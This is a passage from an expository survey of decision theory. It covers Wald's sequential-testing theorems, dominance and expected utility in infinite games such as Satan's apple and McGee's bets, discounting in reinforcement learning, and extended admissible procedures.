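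Suppose that the experimenter follows the same test but makes an arbitrary decision if it is still running after *n* observations. This can add an error only in runs that last that long, and an error increases the loss by at most 1. The expected loss therefore rises by at most 1/(*cn*), which is 0.01 when *c* = 0.01 and *n* = 10,000.

The bound is loose. Limiting the coin test to 100 flips increases its expected loss by less than two millionths, while the bound allows an increase of 1.

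Wald proves a similar bound on how much a limit of *m* observations can raise the lowest achievable average loss. If no error causes a loss greater than *W*, the increase is at most *W*²/(*cm*), whatever the prior. The experimenter can therefore work backwards even though there is no final date, by calculating the best result with at most one observation, then with at most two, and so on. These results approach the best result achievable with no limit on observations. In the task with no deadline, by contrast, waiting looked on every turn as good as finishing, because waiting carried no penalty.

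Some of the best tests have a maximum length even though the rules do not impose one. In one of Wald's examples, the chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely at the start, and the experimenter has to say whether it is below 1/2. The experimenter loses 1 for saying "below" when the chance is 3/4 or more, or "not below" when it is 1/4 or less. Other mistakes carry no loss, and each flip costs 0.004. The experimenter stops if the first three flips are all heads or all tails. If the early flips are more evenly split, a smaller lead is enough to stop later, and Wald's table implies that the test never lasts more than 13 flips. Its expected loss is about 0.025, compared with 0.25 for deciding without any flips.

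In the example where the chance of heads must be 2/3 or 1/3, ten alternating heads and tails leave the odds where they started, so another flip is worth as much as before. In the other example, where the chance can take any value, the same flips suggest that it is near 1/2, where a wrong answer does little harm, so another flip is worth less. *Bounded Stopping Times for a Class of Sequential Bayes Tests* (1981) gives sufficient conditions for a best test to have a maximum length.

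### Wald's theorem for tests of any length

Wald's general theorem allows infinitely many hidden states. Its main conditions are as follows.

- *Errors.* There is a limit to how much a wrong decision can cost.
- *Final decisions.* The set of possible final decisions is compact. Any finite set qualifies, such as accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. If the decision is an estimate of an unknown number, the experimenter can meet the condition by restricting it to a closed interval of finite length.
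- *Price.* Further observations never reduce the total price, and the total exceeds any given amount once there are enough observations.
- *Strategies.* The experimenter can randomise between any two strategies and can cut any strategy short. At each stage, they choose from finitely many possible observations. The set of strategies also contains its own limits.

There is also a technical condition on the observations, which must either come from a countable list of values or have a probability density.

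From these conditions, Wald derives that the set of strategies is *weakly compact*. This means that every infinite sequence of strategies has a subsequence with a kind of limit, a single strategy whose expected loss under every prior is no higher than the lower limit (lim inf) of the subsequence's expected losses. The limit strategy may do better than the subsequence does in the long run, but it can't do worse.

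The stopping game without a price fails this condition, because the payoffs approach 1 while the strategies approach never stopping, which has payoff 0. A price on each observation prevents this. If the expected losses of the strategies in a sequence stay below some level, the probability of a very long run has a single small bound that holds for all of them. The limit strategy therefore also stops with probability one, and its expected loss is no higher. If the expected losses grow without bound, the limit strategy cannot have a higher one.

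The proof of the theorem starts with a strategy σ that is not Bayes. Wald scores every strategy by its risk in each state minus σ's risk there, so σ scores 0 in every state. Weak compactness guarantees that some strategy τ has the lowest possible worst-case score. That score is at most 0, because σ's is 0, so τ does at least as well as σ in every state. Wald shows that τ is Bayes. Since σ is not, their risks must differ in some state, so τ dominates σ.

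Under the conditions above, "Bayes" means *Bayes in the wide sense*, which is weaker than its meaning in the rest of the discussion. A strategy is Bayes in the wide sense if, along some sequence of priors, the gap between its average risk and the lowest possible average risk shrinks to zero. To get a single prior that makes the strategy optimal, Wald also assumes that the set of hidden states is compact and that the loss from each decision varies continuously with the state, uniformly across decisions. Then any strategy that has bounded risk across all the states and is not Bayes in the ordinary sense is dominated by one that is.

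Even the weaker conclusion fails in the game where the player wins by stopping late enough. Under every prior, some stopping time wins almost certainly, so a strategy of always passing falls short of the best achievable result by about the full value of a win. No sequence of priors makes this shortfall approach zero.

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, a paper with the same title as the book, Wald (1949) wanted to avoid assuming that the set of states is compact. The assumption fails for the normal distributions with unit variance and an unknown mean, because the mean can be any number. In practice, an experimenter can usually set limits on the mean, but Wald found the assumption undesirable in a general theory. He removed it for observations from a countable list. For continuous observations, he required only that the set of states be separable, which means that a countable selection of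 states comes as close as we like to all the others. He also removed the assumption that losses vary continuously, since many tests count a decision only as right or wrong.

The theorem also covers Valdes's more detailed hidden states, because a state in Wald's theory may give one particular sequence of flips probability one. We can therefore treat each sequence, together with the correct answer, as a separate state. For coin flips these states form a compact set, so the theorem applies to an experimenter who can randomise and has fixed utilities. It does not cover strategies with unlimited losses in some state, such as waiting for a lead of four, which never ends if the flips alternate forever. The calculation with equal priors showed that this test is nevertheless Bayes.

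### Adding a price to the counting games

Wald's framework does not exactly cover the counting games, because their outcome depends on how the stopping time compares with the hidden integer. But a price has a similar effect on them. Suppose the player wins by stopping at *k* or later, winning is worth 1, and each addition to the count subtracts 0.01 from the payoff. Stopping at *n* then gives at most 1 − 0.01*n*, so stopping at 100 or later never does better than passing and sometimes does worse.

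If the player is certain that *k* is above 100, passing maximises expected utility, because stopping at 100 or earlier loses and stopping later costs more than the win is worth. When counting was free, passing did not maximise expected utility under any prior.

The price also makes other strategies undominated. When counting was free, stopping at 11 dominated stopping at 10. Now stopping at 11 costs an extra 0.01 whenever *k* is 10 or less, so neither dominates the other. Stopping at 10 is optimal for a player who is certain that *k* is 10. In all, 101 deterministic strategies are undominated: passing, and stopping at any number from 0 to 99. The proof for finitely many strategies therefore applies, even though *k* can still be any whole number.

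In the original counting game, the player loses only by stopping exactly at *k*. Let *L* be the utility lost by losing. Without a price, no value of *L* was large enough for a suitable prior to exist. With the price, stopping at *n* is no better than passing if the probability of *n* is at least (1 − 0.01*n*)/(1 + *L*). For the numbers from 0 to 99, these minimum probabilities add up to 50.5/(1 + *L*), so a suitable prior exists if *L* is at least 49.5. With *L* = 99, for example, they add up to 0.505, and the prior can put the remaining probability on 100.

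A much smaller price would work too. At one millionth per turn, the player would have to be certain that *k* is above a million. But Wald requires the total price to grow without limit, because a positive price on every turn is not enough. Suppose the price starts at 0.01 and halves on each turn. The total never reaches 0.02, so for every prior the player can still stop late enough to expect more than they would get by passing. Passing is still undominated, so the counterexample works again.

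A price per turn also makes no difference if the player can name any number in a single turn. Wald's theorem does not cover that version because it requires the set of final decisions to be compact, and the infinitely many numbers do not form a compact set when each wins and loses in different states from the others.

### Hypotheses that cover many states

Most tests compare ranges of values, such as whether a treatment's average effect lies between −1 and 1. The hypothesis under test is the *null hypothesis*, and its rival is the *alternative*. The *closure* of a hypothesis is the set of states it covers together with any boundary points. Brown, Cohen and Strawderman (1980), in *Complete Classes for Sequential Tests of Hypotheses*, look for complete classes in three models:

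- The closure of the null hypothesis is compact and the first observation has a positive price.
- The closure of the null hypothesis is compact, the first observation is free, and the observations come from an *exponential family*, a class of distributions that includes the normal and the binomial.
- The observations come from an exponential family with one unknown parameter, and the hypotheses are one-sided, so that one covers low values and the other high values.

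When the first observation has a price, they report that the Bayes tests form a complete class under very mild conditions. The alternative hypothesis can be unbounded, whereas the version of Wald's theorem that guarantees a single prior assumes a bounded set of states. They note that most of the corresponding results for fixed-size samples differ considerably.

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and the first observation costs 0.01. An experimenter who gives the null hypothesis a probability below 0.01 should reject it at once, because the expected cost of rejecting it is lower than the price of the observation. So in any sequence of priors under which observing is worthwhile, the null hypothesis keeps a probability of at least 0.01. If the closure of the null hypothesis is compact, that probability also cannot drift towards infinitely distant states. With a fixed sample, the experimenter has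 the data whatever the prior, so the price sets no such minimum.

For some problems the paper establishes only an *essentially complete* class, meaning that for every test, the class contains one whose risk is at least as low in every state. This is still enough for the link if all the tests in the class are Bayes, as with Wald's theorem of 1947. *Properties of Bayes Sequential Tests* later strengthened some of these results to complete classes by proving that the risk of a Bayes test varies continuously with the state. It assumes that the boundary shared by the two hypotheses is compact. It also shows that the chance of a Bayes test lasting beyond *n* observations falls at least exponentially with *n*, as in the coin example.

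Brown, Cohen and Strawderman (1989), in *Correction*, withdrew two of the 1980 paper's theorems as originally stated, but the rest of the paper stands. The corrected version of one theorem still gives an essentially complete class with minimal assumptions about the distributions. The other, which gives a complete class, now holds only for one-sided tests in a one-parameter exponential family.

### When observation is free

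If flipping the coin costs nothing, waiting for a lead of five dominates waiting for a lead of four, waiting for six dominates waiting for five, and so on. More generally, waiting for a large enough lead dominates any test with a positive chance of error in both states.

If never deciding counts as an error, the only undominated tests are always declaring that the coin favours heads and always declaring that it favours tails. The first is never wrong if the coin favours heads. No test whose verdict depends on the flips can match this, because any finite series of flips can come from either coin, so a test that sometimes declares for tails will sometimes do so when the coin favours heads.

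Each of these tests maximises expected utility only for someone who is already certain of the answer. Avoiding dominated tests therefore still implies maximising expected utility, as it must with two hidden states, but the Bayes tests no longer form a complete class. For example, always declaring for heads does not dominate waiting for a lead of four, because waiting does far better if the coin favours tails. Choosing a dominated test is plainly more sensible here, since an undominated one would require the experimenter to ignore unlimited free evidence.

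Any positive price restores a best test for every prior. With equal priors and a price of 0.001 per flip, the best test stops at a lead of eight and has an expected loss of about 0.028. As the price approaches zero, the required lead grows without limit and the expected loss approaches zero, but no test has zero loss in both states.

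## Endless games and the effect of discounting

If every turn has a price, continuing eventually becomes pointless. An endless game may have no such price, and infinitely many choices can then affect the outcome. Avoiding dominated strategies still implies maximising expected utility under the conditions that guarantee this in shorter games, such as finitely many hidden states and a complete ranking that numbers can represent. The converse can fail, because choices that each maximise expected utility can together form a dominated strategy.

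### Satan's apple

The simplest example comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes. She must leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many, but there is no penalty for taking finitely many. She wants above all to stay, and then to have as much apple as possible.

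Suppose piece *n* makes up 1/2ⁿ of the apple, and Eve's utility is the share she eats, minus 10 if she has to leave. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because it gives her an extra half of the apple and doesn't affect whether she has to leave. She has to leave only if she takes infinitely many pieces, and one piece can't change that. The same reasoning applies to every other piece. But taking them all gives her 1 − 10 = −9, which is worse than the 0 she gets from taking none.

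Taking the first *n* pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so Eve can always improve on a finite set by adding a piece. Taking infinitely many pieces is worse than taking none. Every strategy is therefore dominated, as in the games with no best stopping time.

Arntzenius and colleagues explain why reasoning about one piece at a time seems so convincing. Suppose someone has finitely many outfits to choose from, and swapping in green trousers would improve any outfit without them. The best outfit must then include the green trousers. This reasoning works only if there is a best outfit. There is no best set of pieces for Eve, so she can't conclude that she should choose a set that includes piece 1. If she decides about all the pieces at once, she should compare complete sets and take some large finite number of pieces.

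Eve may instead have to decide about the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself to a plan, such as taking only the first million pieces, her position is the same as before. If she can't, her decision depends on how she expects each choice to affect the later ones. If she is sure that taking piece 1 would lead her to take them all, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she should take piece 1, and then every other piece for the same reason. Intending to stop after a million doesn't help, because the next piece will still be worth taking when she gets to it.

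Arntzenius and colleagues accept that this Eve is perfectly rational and gets herself thrown out. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37.

Binding also has to be extremely reliable. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if Eve resolves to refuse every piece but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each, she will take infinitely many with probability 1.

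Every strategy available to Eve is dominated, but an agent can also end up with a dominated strategy when an undominated one is available. In another example from Arntzenius and colleagues, Fred says "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many turns, and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so "0" is as good as "1" on every turn. If Fred always says "0", none of his choices has a lower expected utility than the alternative, but he wins nothing. Always saying "1" would have won the prize, and no strategy dominates it. Arntzenius and colleagues consider Fred irrational only if he could have formed the intention to keep saying "1" but didn't.

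### McGee's bets

Nothing is hidden from Eve or Fred. The philosopher Vann McGee created a similar problem with coin flips in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), for players whose utilities have no upper limit. *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) sets out the bets with the amounts below, which we can treat as units of utility. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails.

| Bet | Loss | Win | Expected value |
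|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if toss 1 is heads | 3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 12 if it is on toss 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 3 | 12 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 32 if it is on toss 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| 4 | 32 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 80 if it is on toss 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

The series continues in the same way forever. Each bet is worth 1 on average, so a player who considers them separately will accept them all. If the first tails is on toss 1, the player wins 3 on bet 1 and loses 4 on bet 2. If it is on toss 2, they lose 1 on bet 1, win 12 on bet 2 and lose 12 on bet 3. If it comes later, the next bet again cancels the win, and the player ends up losing 1. They also lose 1 if the coin never lands tails.

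Suppose the player accepts only the first *N* bets. They are in effect paying 1 for a ticket that wins (*N* + 1) × 2ᴺ if the first tails is on toss *N*, and nothing otherwise. With ten bets, the ticket has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 11,264, so its expected value is 11 and the player gains 10 on average. With each additional bet, the player exchanges the ticket for one that has half the chance of winning but a prize more than twice as large, which raises the expected value. A player who accepts every bet never stops exchanging tickets, so they have paid 1 and are left with no ticket.

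Refusing all of McGee's bets dominates accepting them all. No strategy dominates refusing them all, because any other selection of bets loses in some state. Refusing them all also maximises expected utility for someone who is certain that the coin will never land tails, so the bets are not a counterexample to the link between avoiding dominated strategies and maximising expected utility. But if the coin is fair, no selection of bets is best, since the first *N* + 1 bets are always worth more than the first *N*. Someone who considers each bet separately will accept them all, which is worth −1.

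### Whose fault is the loss?

An upper limit on utility would prevent this. If no prize could be worth more than 1,000, the series would have to end with bet 6, which pays 448, because bet 7 pays 1,024. A player who accepted all six would have a 1 in 64 chance of coming out 447 ahead. Lopez-Wild cites the statistician David Freedman's more general theorem that someone with a countably additive prior is safe from infinite Dutch books as long as the running total of the bets stays within fixed limits in every state.

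One could conclude that rational agents must have bounded utilities, and Yudkowsky, in *Trust in Bayes*, took this to be McGee's conclusion. McGee did write that with infinitely many bets and unbounded utilities, "no rational plan of action is available". But he also called it unreasonable to demand a bound, in a passage quoted in *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020). He argued that if utilities were bounded, there would be some future date for which we should give up a thousand years of utter happiness, starting then, for a Snickers bar today.

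Arntzenius and colleagues also reject a bound on utility. They imagine that Methuselah would give up a certain dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension were long enough. This preference seems coherent, but a one-in-a-million chance of an extension can be worth more than a dollar only if the extension is worth more than a million times as much as the dollar. As the chance shrinks, the required value grows without limit.

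Arntzenius and colleagues mainly argue that vulnerability to an infinite Dutch book is no evidence of irrationality. The usual reasoning assumes that anyone who considers each bet favourable must also consider the whole package favourable. Eve's apple is a counterexample that involves no chance. Someone who can decide on all the bets together should choose a good package, but someone who has to decide on them one at a time, and cannot bind their later self, may lose without being irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues refuse to add a rule that would make the sequence as a whole irrational, because people only face individual decisions.

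Yudkowsky largely agrees. He sees no reason why the rational choice in the endless game should be the limit of the rational choices in finite games, since the value of accepting every bet is not the limit of the values of accepting finitely many. He adds that a bound would not remove the problem. In his example, someone can have 0.50 today, 0.75 tomorrow, 0.875 the day after, and so on, so there is again no best time to stop.

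In the comments, Neel Krishnaswami replied that this abandons the point of expected utility. He argued that we want the expected value of a series of bets to equal the sum of their expected values, so that choosing by expected value gives the best result. Without that guarantee, he said, Yudkowsky was no longer choosing by expected utility and was accepting Dutch books as rational. This fairly describes what Yudkowsky gives up. But Yudkowsky is right that bounding utility is not enough, since Eve's utility never exceeds 1.

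In such cases, the choices converge on a limit whose utility is far below the limit of their utilities. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this a discontinuity at infinity. It notes that agents like Eve are open to a money pump although their preferences have no obvious defect, which casts doubt on money-pump arguments unless binding or something similar can solve the problem. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against the defence based on binding. The claim that a decision rule is blameless whenever it ruins only people who cannot bind themselves has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and he thinks we should reject it.

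### Lin's two tickets

Russell and Isaacs describe a case with only two turns in which not every strategy is dominated. It uses the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first heads has a 1/2ⁿ chance of landing on flip n, where it pays $2ⁿ, so each possible n adds $1 to the expected value. The gamble is therefore worth more than any finite amount to someone who values every dollar equally, although it always pays a finite amount.

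Lin is such a person, and she owns a ticket for this gamble. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket for a separate but identical gamble in exchange for hers. The trip to meet him costs $50, so Lin expects to gain $50 and sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. The swap would now bring her $116, but her own ticket is still worth more than any finite amount to her, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid. In every state she ends up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home, and no strategy dominates staying at home.

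Foresight doesn't always protect Lin. In a variant, the stranger will visit her, tell her what her ticket is worth, and then offer his for $100. She can predict that she will accept, because any finite result will disappoint her. For now, she would rather not pay $100 for an equivalent ticket, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. Meeting him and keeping her ticket would have left her $50 better off in every state.

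Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to Lin's violation of the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. Under this principle, if exactly one of a list of possibilities is true, and one option is at least as good as another given each of them, then it must be at least as good overall. The list may be infinite as long as each possibility has positive probability. Savage's sure-thing principle requires the same for finite lists. A standard argument for Savage's version is that people who violate it choose dominated strategies and pay to avoid information, and Lin does both.

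They use this to challenge the defence by Arntzenius and colleagues. If Lin is blameless because neither of her choices was wrong when she made it, then so is someone who ends up with a dominated strategy by violating Savage's principle in a finite game. So anyone who uses dominated strategies in finite games to argue for maximising expected utility cannot easily dismiss the same argument in infinite games.

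But Russell and Isaacs do not conclude that utilities must be bounded. Suppose Maggie can go to an aquarium, go to a park or stay at home, and prefers any increase in the chance of the aquarium, however small, to any increase in the chance of the park. Her preferences satisfy the principle, although no real-valued utility function can represent them. The principle rules out an endless sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed baseline. Methuselah's preferences allow such a sequence. Russell and Isaacs find his preferences innocent and their own argument strong, and say they are not sure what to think.

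### Dominance as a test of rationality

If rational utilities must be bounded, it is fair to judge a player irrational for losing to McGee's bets. But by the same test, Eve would be irrational too, even though her utilities are bounded and she made no mistake about any single piece.

If Arntzenius and colleagues are right, a dominated result in an endless game may show only that the player could not commit to a plan. The coherence argument would then also need the premise that advanced agents can bind themselves. This claim about their abilities is plausible for an agent that can store a plan and follow it, much as Thornley's policy relies on a record of refused options. Russell and Isaacs are less impressed by commitment, because they think telling Lin to stick to a plan that has come to look bad amounts to using decision theory for one very special decision and no others.

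Russell and Isaacs's own argument counts against choosing a strategy only if an undominated strategy dominates it. Lin and Fred both fail by that standard. Someone who accepts all of McGee's bets also fails if we compare strategies state by state, because refusing them all is undominated. (Russell and Isaacs count McGee's case among those in which every strategy is dominated, which is true only if we compare expected values.) Eve passes even if she takes every piece, since any strategy that dominates hers is dominated too. That seems too lenient, because she could have been 9 units better off by taking nothing.

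### How discounting helps

A common way to avoid these problems is to give later rewards less weight. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its value if it comes one turn later, 0.81 if two turns later, and so on. If no reward exceeds 1, everything after the first 100 turns adds less than 0.0003 to the total. Two plans that agree for long enough therefore have almost the same value.

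*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a similar condition, *horizon continuity*, among seven axioms for rational planning. The value of following one plan for *n* turns and then switching to another must approach the value of the first plan as *n* grows. Eve's preferences violate this because taking *n* pieces and then no more is worth almost 1 for large *n*, but taking them all is worth −9. Fred's preferences also violate it because saying "1" for *n* turns and "0" from then on wins nothing, however large *n* is.

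Discounting guarantees a best plan if there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards are bounded. Some infinite list of plans has values that approach the least upper bound on the value of any plan. There are only finitely many ways to act on the first turn, so infinitely many plans on the list give the same instructions for that turn. Infinitely many of those also give the same instructions for the second turn, and so on. Together, these shared instructions form a complete plan. For any number of turns, plans arbitrarily far down the list match it for that long. Plans that match for many turns have nearly equal values because later rewards are heavily discounted, so the complete plan's value equals the least upper bound.

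With discounting, a plan is also optimal if no change to a single action, from any position, would improve it. If another plan were better by an amount *d*, the player could follow it until the remaining turns could change the total value by less than *d*, and then return to the original plan. This combined plan would still be better than the original and would depart from it on only finitely many turns. The player could then undo these departures one at a time, starting with the last. No step would lower the value, because each would remove a single departure from the original plan. But the last step would restore the original plan, which would then be at least as good as the combined plan. This is a contradiction, so no better plan exists.

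In the ordinary case, where the player adds up discounted rewards, the best continuation depends only on the current state. Past rewards are the same whatever the player does next, and the discounting accumulated so far scales all future rewards by the same factor. Some optimal policy is therefore *stationary*, meaning it treats a state the same way whenever it occurs.

In Yudkowsky's example of the growing payment, a discount factor of 0.9 per day makes the first four payments worth 0.5, 0.675, 0.709 and 0.683 today, so the player should wait and take the third. However, discounting doesn't help if the rewards grow too quickly. McGee's stakes more than double each time, so they would still grow without limit after applying a factor of 0.9 per turn. Discounting also doesn't help Eve choose, because her penalty depends on the whole infinite sequence rather than on any particular turn, so a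 sum of discounted rewards cannot represent it.

### Several objectives

Even with discounting, an optimal policy may not exist if the player cares about several kinds of reward. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) studies players who add up the discounted rewards of each kind separately and then apply a utility function to the totals.

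One of his examples has a single state and two actions. On each turn, the player earns either 1 unit of *x* or 1,000 units of *y*, and the discount factor is 0.1. The player's utility is the sum of the two totals if both are positive, and minus 1 divided by that sum if one of them is zero. More of either reward is always better, but the player badly needs at least a little of each.

The player should therefore earn *x* once and *y* on every other turn. Earning *x* on the first turn gives a utility of about 112, on the second about 1,011 and on the third about 1,101. The later the player does it, the closer the utility gets to 1,111, but a player who never does it gets slightly less than zero. Randomising doesn't produce a best policy either. A player who chooses *x* with probability 1/1,000 on every turn has an expected utility of about 1,110, but a smaller probability would be better. (Only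 the two stationary policies that never randomise have negative utility here, although Rodriguez-Soto says that they all do.) This game also has no best stopping time, even though it has one state, two actions and a steep discount.

The utility function causes this by jumping as the total of *x* reaches zero. Rodriguez-Soto gives conditions that exclude such cases, and they depend on how the player handles chance:

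- *Utility of the average totals.* If the utility function is continuous, then for each starting state some stationary policy is optimal, because the average totals that policies can achieve form a closed and bounded set. A single policy is optimal from every state if utility is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum of the totals.
- *Average utility of the totals.* This is expected utility in the usual sense. A single stationary policy is optimal from every state if utility is itself a weighted sum of the totals, with or without a constant added. For other continuous functions, he derives a stationary optimal policy for each starting state from an unproved assumption, that stationary policies can produce any total that other policies can.

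With continuous utility, an optimal policy exists in the second case, and the proof doesn't need the assumption. Late turns hardly change the totals, and therefore the utility, so the argument about a list of plans still applies. But the optimal policy need not be stationary. Suppose a player can earn 0 or 1 on each turn, has a discount factor of 0.1, and wants a total as close as possible to 0.1. Earning 1 on the second turn only gives exactly 0.1. A stationary policy can't guarantee this, because there is only one state and the policy must give the same chance of earning 1 on every turn. The assumption holds here, since a player who flips a coin each turn could produce any total that other policies can, but the conclusion about stationary policies is still false.

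Utility functions that are not weighted sums can also make players disagree with their earlier plans. In another of his examples, utility is *x*² + *y*². The player first earns (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). At the start, the player prefers (4, 4), because it brings the total to (5, 4), with a utility of 41, while (0, 6) brings it to (1, 6), with a utility of 37. But if the player counts only future rewards after the first turn, they prefer (0, 6), which has a utility of 36, to (4, 4), which has 32. A player who keeps a record of what they have already earned has no reason to change the plan.

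### A counterexample that survives discounting

Discounting does not restore the link between avoiding dominated strategies and maximising expected utility in the stop-late-enough game, where the player wins by stopping at the hidden integer *k* or later. Suppose the payoff for stopping at *n* is 0.9ⁿ × *G* for a win and −0.9ⁿ × *L* for a loss. Passing gives 0, as does never stopping, because the player then neither wins nor loses.

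Passing is undominated even if the player can randomise, because any strategy that might stop has a negative average payoff for large enough *k*.

No ordinary prior supports passing either. Discounting multiplies the expected utility of stopping at *n* by 0.9ⁿ, which makes it smaller but cannot make a positive number negative. With *L* = 99, *G* = 1 and a prior of 1/2 for 0, 1/4 for 1 and so on, stopping at 6 is worth about 0.22 without discounting and about 0.12 with it. Subtracting an amount from the payoff for each turn is different because it can make a positive expected utility negative.

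With discounting, every prior has a best strategy, which was not true in the original game. Under the prior above, the best strategy is to stop at 9, which has an expected utility of about 0.35. Stopping at a given number is also no longer dominated by stopping one turn later, because a later win is worth less. But passing is still an undominated strategy that is not optimal under any prior.

This result depends on taking the discounted payoffs as the player's utilities. If the payoffs only rank the outcomes, other utilities can make passing the better choice. Suppose winning at *n* has a utility of 0.9ⁿ, losing at *n* has a utility of −2 − 0.9ⁿ, and the probability that *k* is above *n* is 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. The possible win then adds at most 0.9ⁿ to the expected utility of stopping at *n*, while the possible loss subtracts at least 2 × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, or 1.8 × 0.9ⁿ, so passing is better than stopping at any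 number. These utilities keep the ranking but lack the continuity that discounting provides, since even a very late loss is at least 2 units worse than never stopping.

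## Restoring the link by changing the states or the priors

In the stop-late-enough game, where the player wins by stopping at the hidden integer *k* or later, passing is the only undominated strategy. A prior that supports passing would have to put some probability above every whole number. There are several ways to do this, none of which limits the length of the game.

### A state beyond every integer

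The simplest way is to add a hidden state, ∞, in which no waiting time is long enough. Every way of playing loses in this state, while passing still gives 0. If ∞ has probability *q*, the chance of winning is at most 1 − *q*, however late the player stops. Passing is therefore optimal exactly when *q* is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *L* = 99 and *G* = 1, a probability of 1% is enough, and the player can spread the other 99% over the integers in any way. For any *n*, stopping at *n* + 1 still dominates stopping at *n*, so passing remains the only undominated strategy, and it now maximises expected utility.

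Adding the state ∞ makes the set of hidden states compact. The integers alone are not compact, because no subsequence of 0, 1, 2, … approaches an integer. With ∞ included, every sequence either repeats some state infinitely often or has a subsequence that approaches ∞. Payoffs also vary continuously, since each strategy's average payoff in state *k* approaches its payoff in ∞ as *k* grows.

Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, prove a general theorem for problems of this kind. They call a strategy *extended admissible* if no other strategy beats it by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. Every undominated strategy is extended admissible, but so are some dominated ones. For example, stopping at 11 dominates stopping at 10, but it doesn't win by a fixed amount in every state, because the two tie unless *k* is 11. In some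 games no strategy is extended admissible. In the stopping game that pays 1 − 1/*n*, where nothing is hidden, stopping on turn 2*n* always beats stopping on turn *n* by 1/(2*n*).

The theorem assumes that the set of states is compact (and Hausdorff, a mild condition that keeps distinct states apart) and that every strategy's expected loss is finite and varies continuously with the state. A strategy is then extended admissible, among lotteries over finitely many deterministic strategies, exactly when it maximises expected utility for some ordinary prior. A strategy that maximises expected utility must be extended admissible, because a rival that was better by a fixed amount in every state would be better by at least that amount on average. Conversely, if players can randomise, any extended admissible strategy they choose maximises expected utility for some prior. Wald's similar theorem needed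 much stronger continuity conditions.

Compactness is not enough without continuity. In one of Duanmu and Roy's examples, the hidden state is a number *t* from 0 to 1. A coin lands heads with probability *t*, except that it always lands heads if *t* is 0. The player sees one flip and guesses the probability of heads, and the loss is the square of the error. Always guessing 0 is undominated, because any other strategy does worse when *t* is positive but small enough. But it is not optimal under any prior. The best guess is the average probability of heads given the flip, which is always positive because the coin never has a zero chance of heads. The states form a compact set, but the chance of heads is close to 0 when *t* is small and positive, and 1 when *t* is 0.

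The added state must therefore be a limit of the others. In the original counting game, the player loses only by stopping exactly at *k*. Any given stopping number wins once *k* is large enough, so in the limit state every number wins. Giving this state some probability makes passing look worse. Adding a state in which every number loses would make passing optimal, but that state resembles none of the others, and if we could add any state we liked, we could make any strategy optimal.

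In the game with batches of tickets, no ticket is marked in the limit state. For a player certain of that state, never betting is optimal, but so is every other strategy. The host would also open batches forever in that state, so it would no longer be true that every run ends.

A more basic difficulty is that the player knows from the rules that *k* is an integer. Adding ∞ therefore does not restore the link in the game as described, though it makes sense for someone who suspects that waiting may never work.

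### Limits of Bayes strategies and improper priors

Statisticians more often keep the states and relax the definition of a Bayes strategy. Their standard example is a single measurement *x* of an unknown quantity, with a normally distributed error of variance 1. The player guesses the quantity and loses the square of the difference between the guess and the true value. Guessing *x* is undominated, but it isn't optimal under any ordinary prior. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance *v*, the best guess is *xv*/(*v* + 1), which approaches *x* as *v* grows.

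Guessing *x* is thus a limit of Bayes strategies. Polson and Zantedeschi restate the classical result that every undominated procedure is either Bayes or a limit of Bayes procedures, under assumptions that include compactness and a closed set of available risks. Another approach uses an *improper prior*, whose total weight is infinite. If the player spreads weight evenly over the number line and applies Bayes' rule mechanically, the best guess is exactly *x*. In 1963, Jerome Sacks proved that improper priors of some kind support every undominated estimator in a certain family of problems.

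Neither condition guarantees that a strategy is undominated. With three or more unknown quantities, each with its own measurement, guessing that each quantity equals its measurement is still a limit of Bayes strategies and still optimal under the uniform improper prior. But Charles Stein showed in 1956 that another strategy dominates it.

A method named after Colin Blyth shows why the number of quantities matters. With one quantity and *v* = 10,000, guessing *x* has an average loss about 0.0001 above the lowest possible, so no strategy can improve on it by more than that. The prior gives an interval of length 1 near zero a probability of about 0.004. A dominating rival that was better by 0.1 throughout that interval would gain at least 0.0004 on average, which is impossible. A larger *v* rules out smaller improvements. With three quantities, the shortfall is about 0.0003, but a cube with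 sides of length 1 has a probability of only about 0.00000006, which is too small for the argument to work.

Passing in the stop-late-enough game is not a limit of Bayes strategies. Under any ordinary prior, the player can make the chance of winning as close to 1 as they like, so a Bayes strategy must win with certainty. It must then be certain to win in at least one state *k*, so it always stops at *k* or later. It therefore also wins with certainty in state 0, where passing gets nothing, so no sequence of Bayes strategies has payoffs that approach those of passing.

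An improper prior does support passing. If every integer has weight 1, stopping at *n* wins in *n* + 1 states and loses in infinitely many, so its weighted total is minus infinity, compared with 0 for passing. But these weights are not probabilities, so the player can't use them to work out, for example, how likely *k* is to be even.

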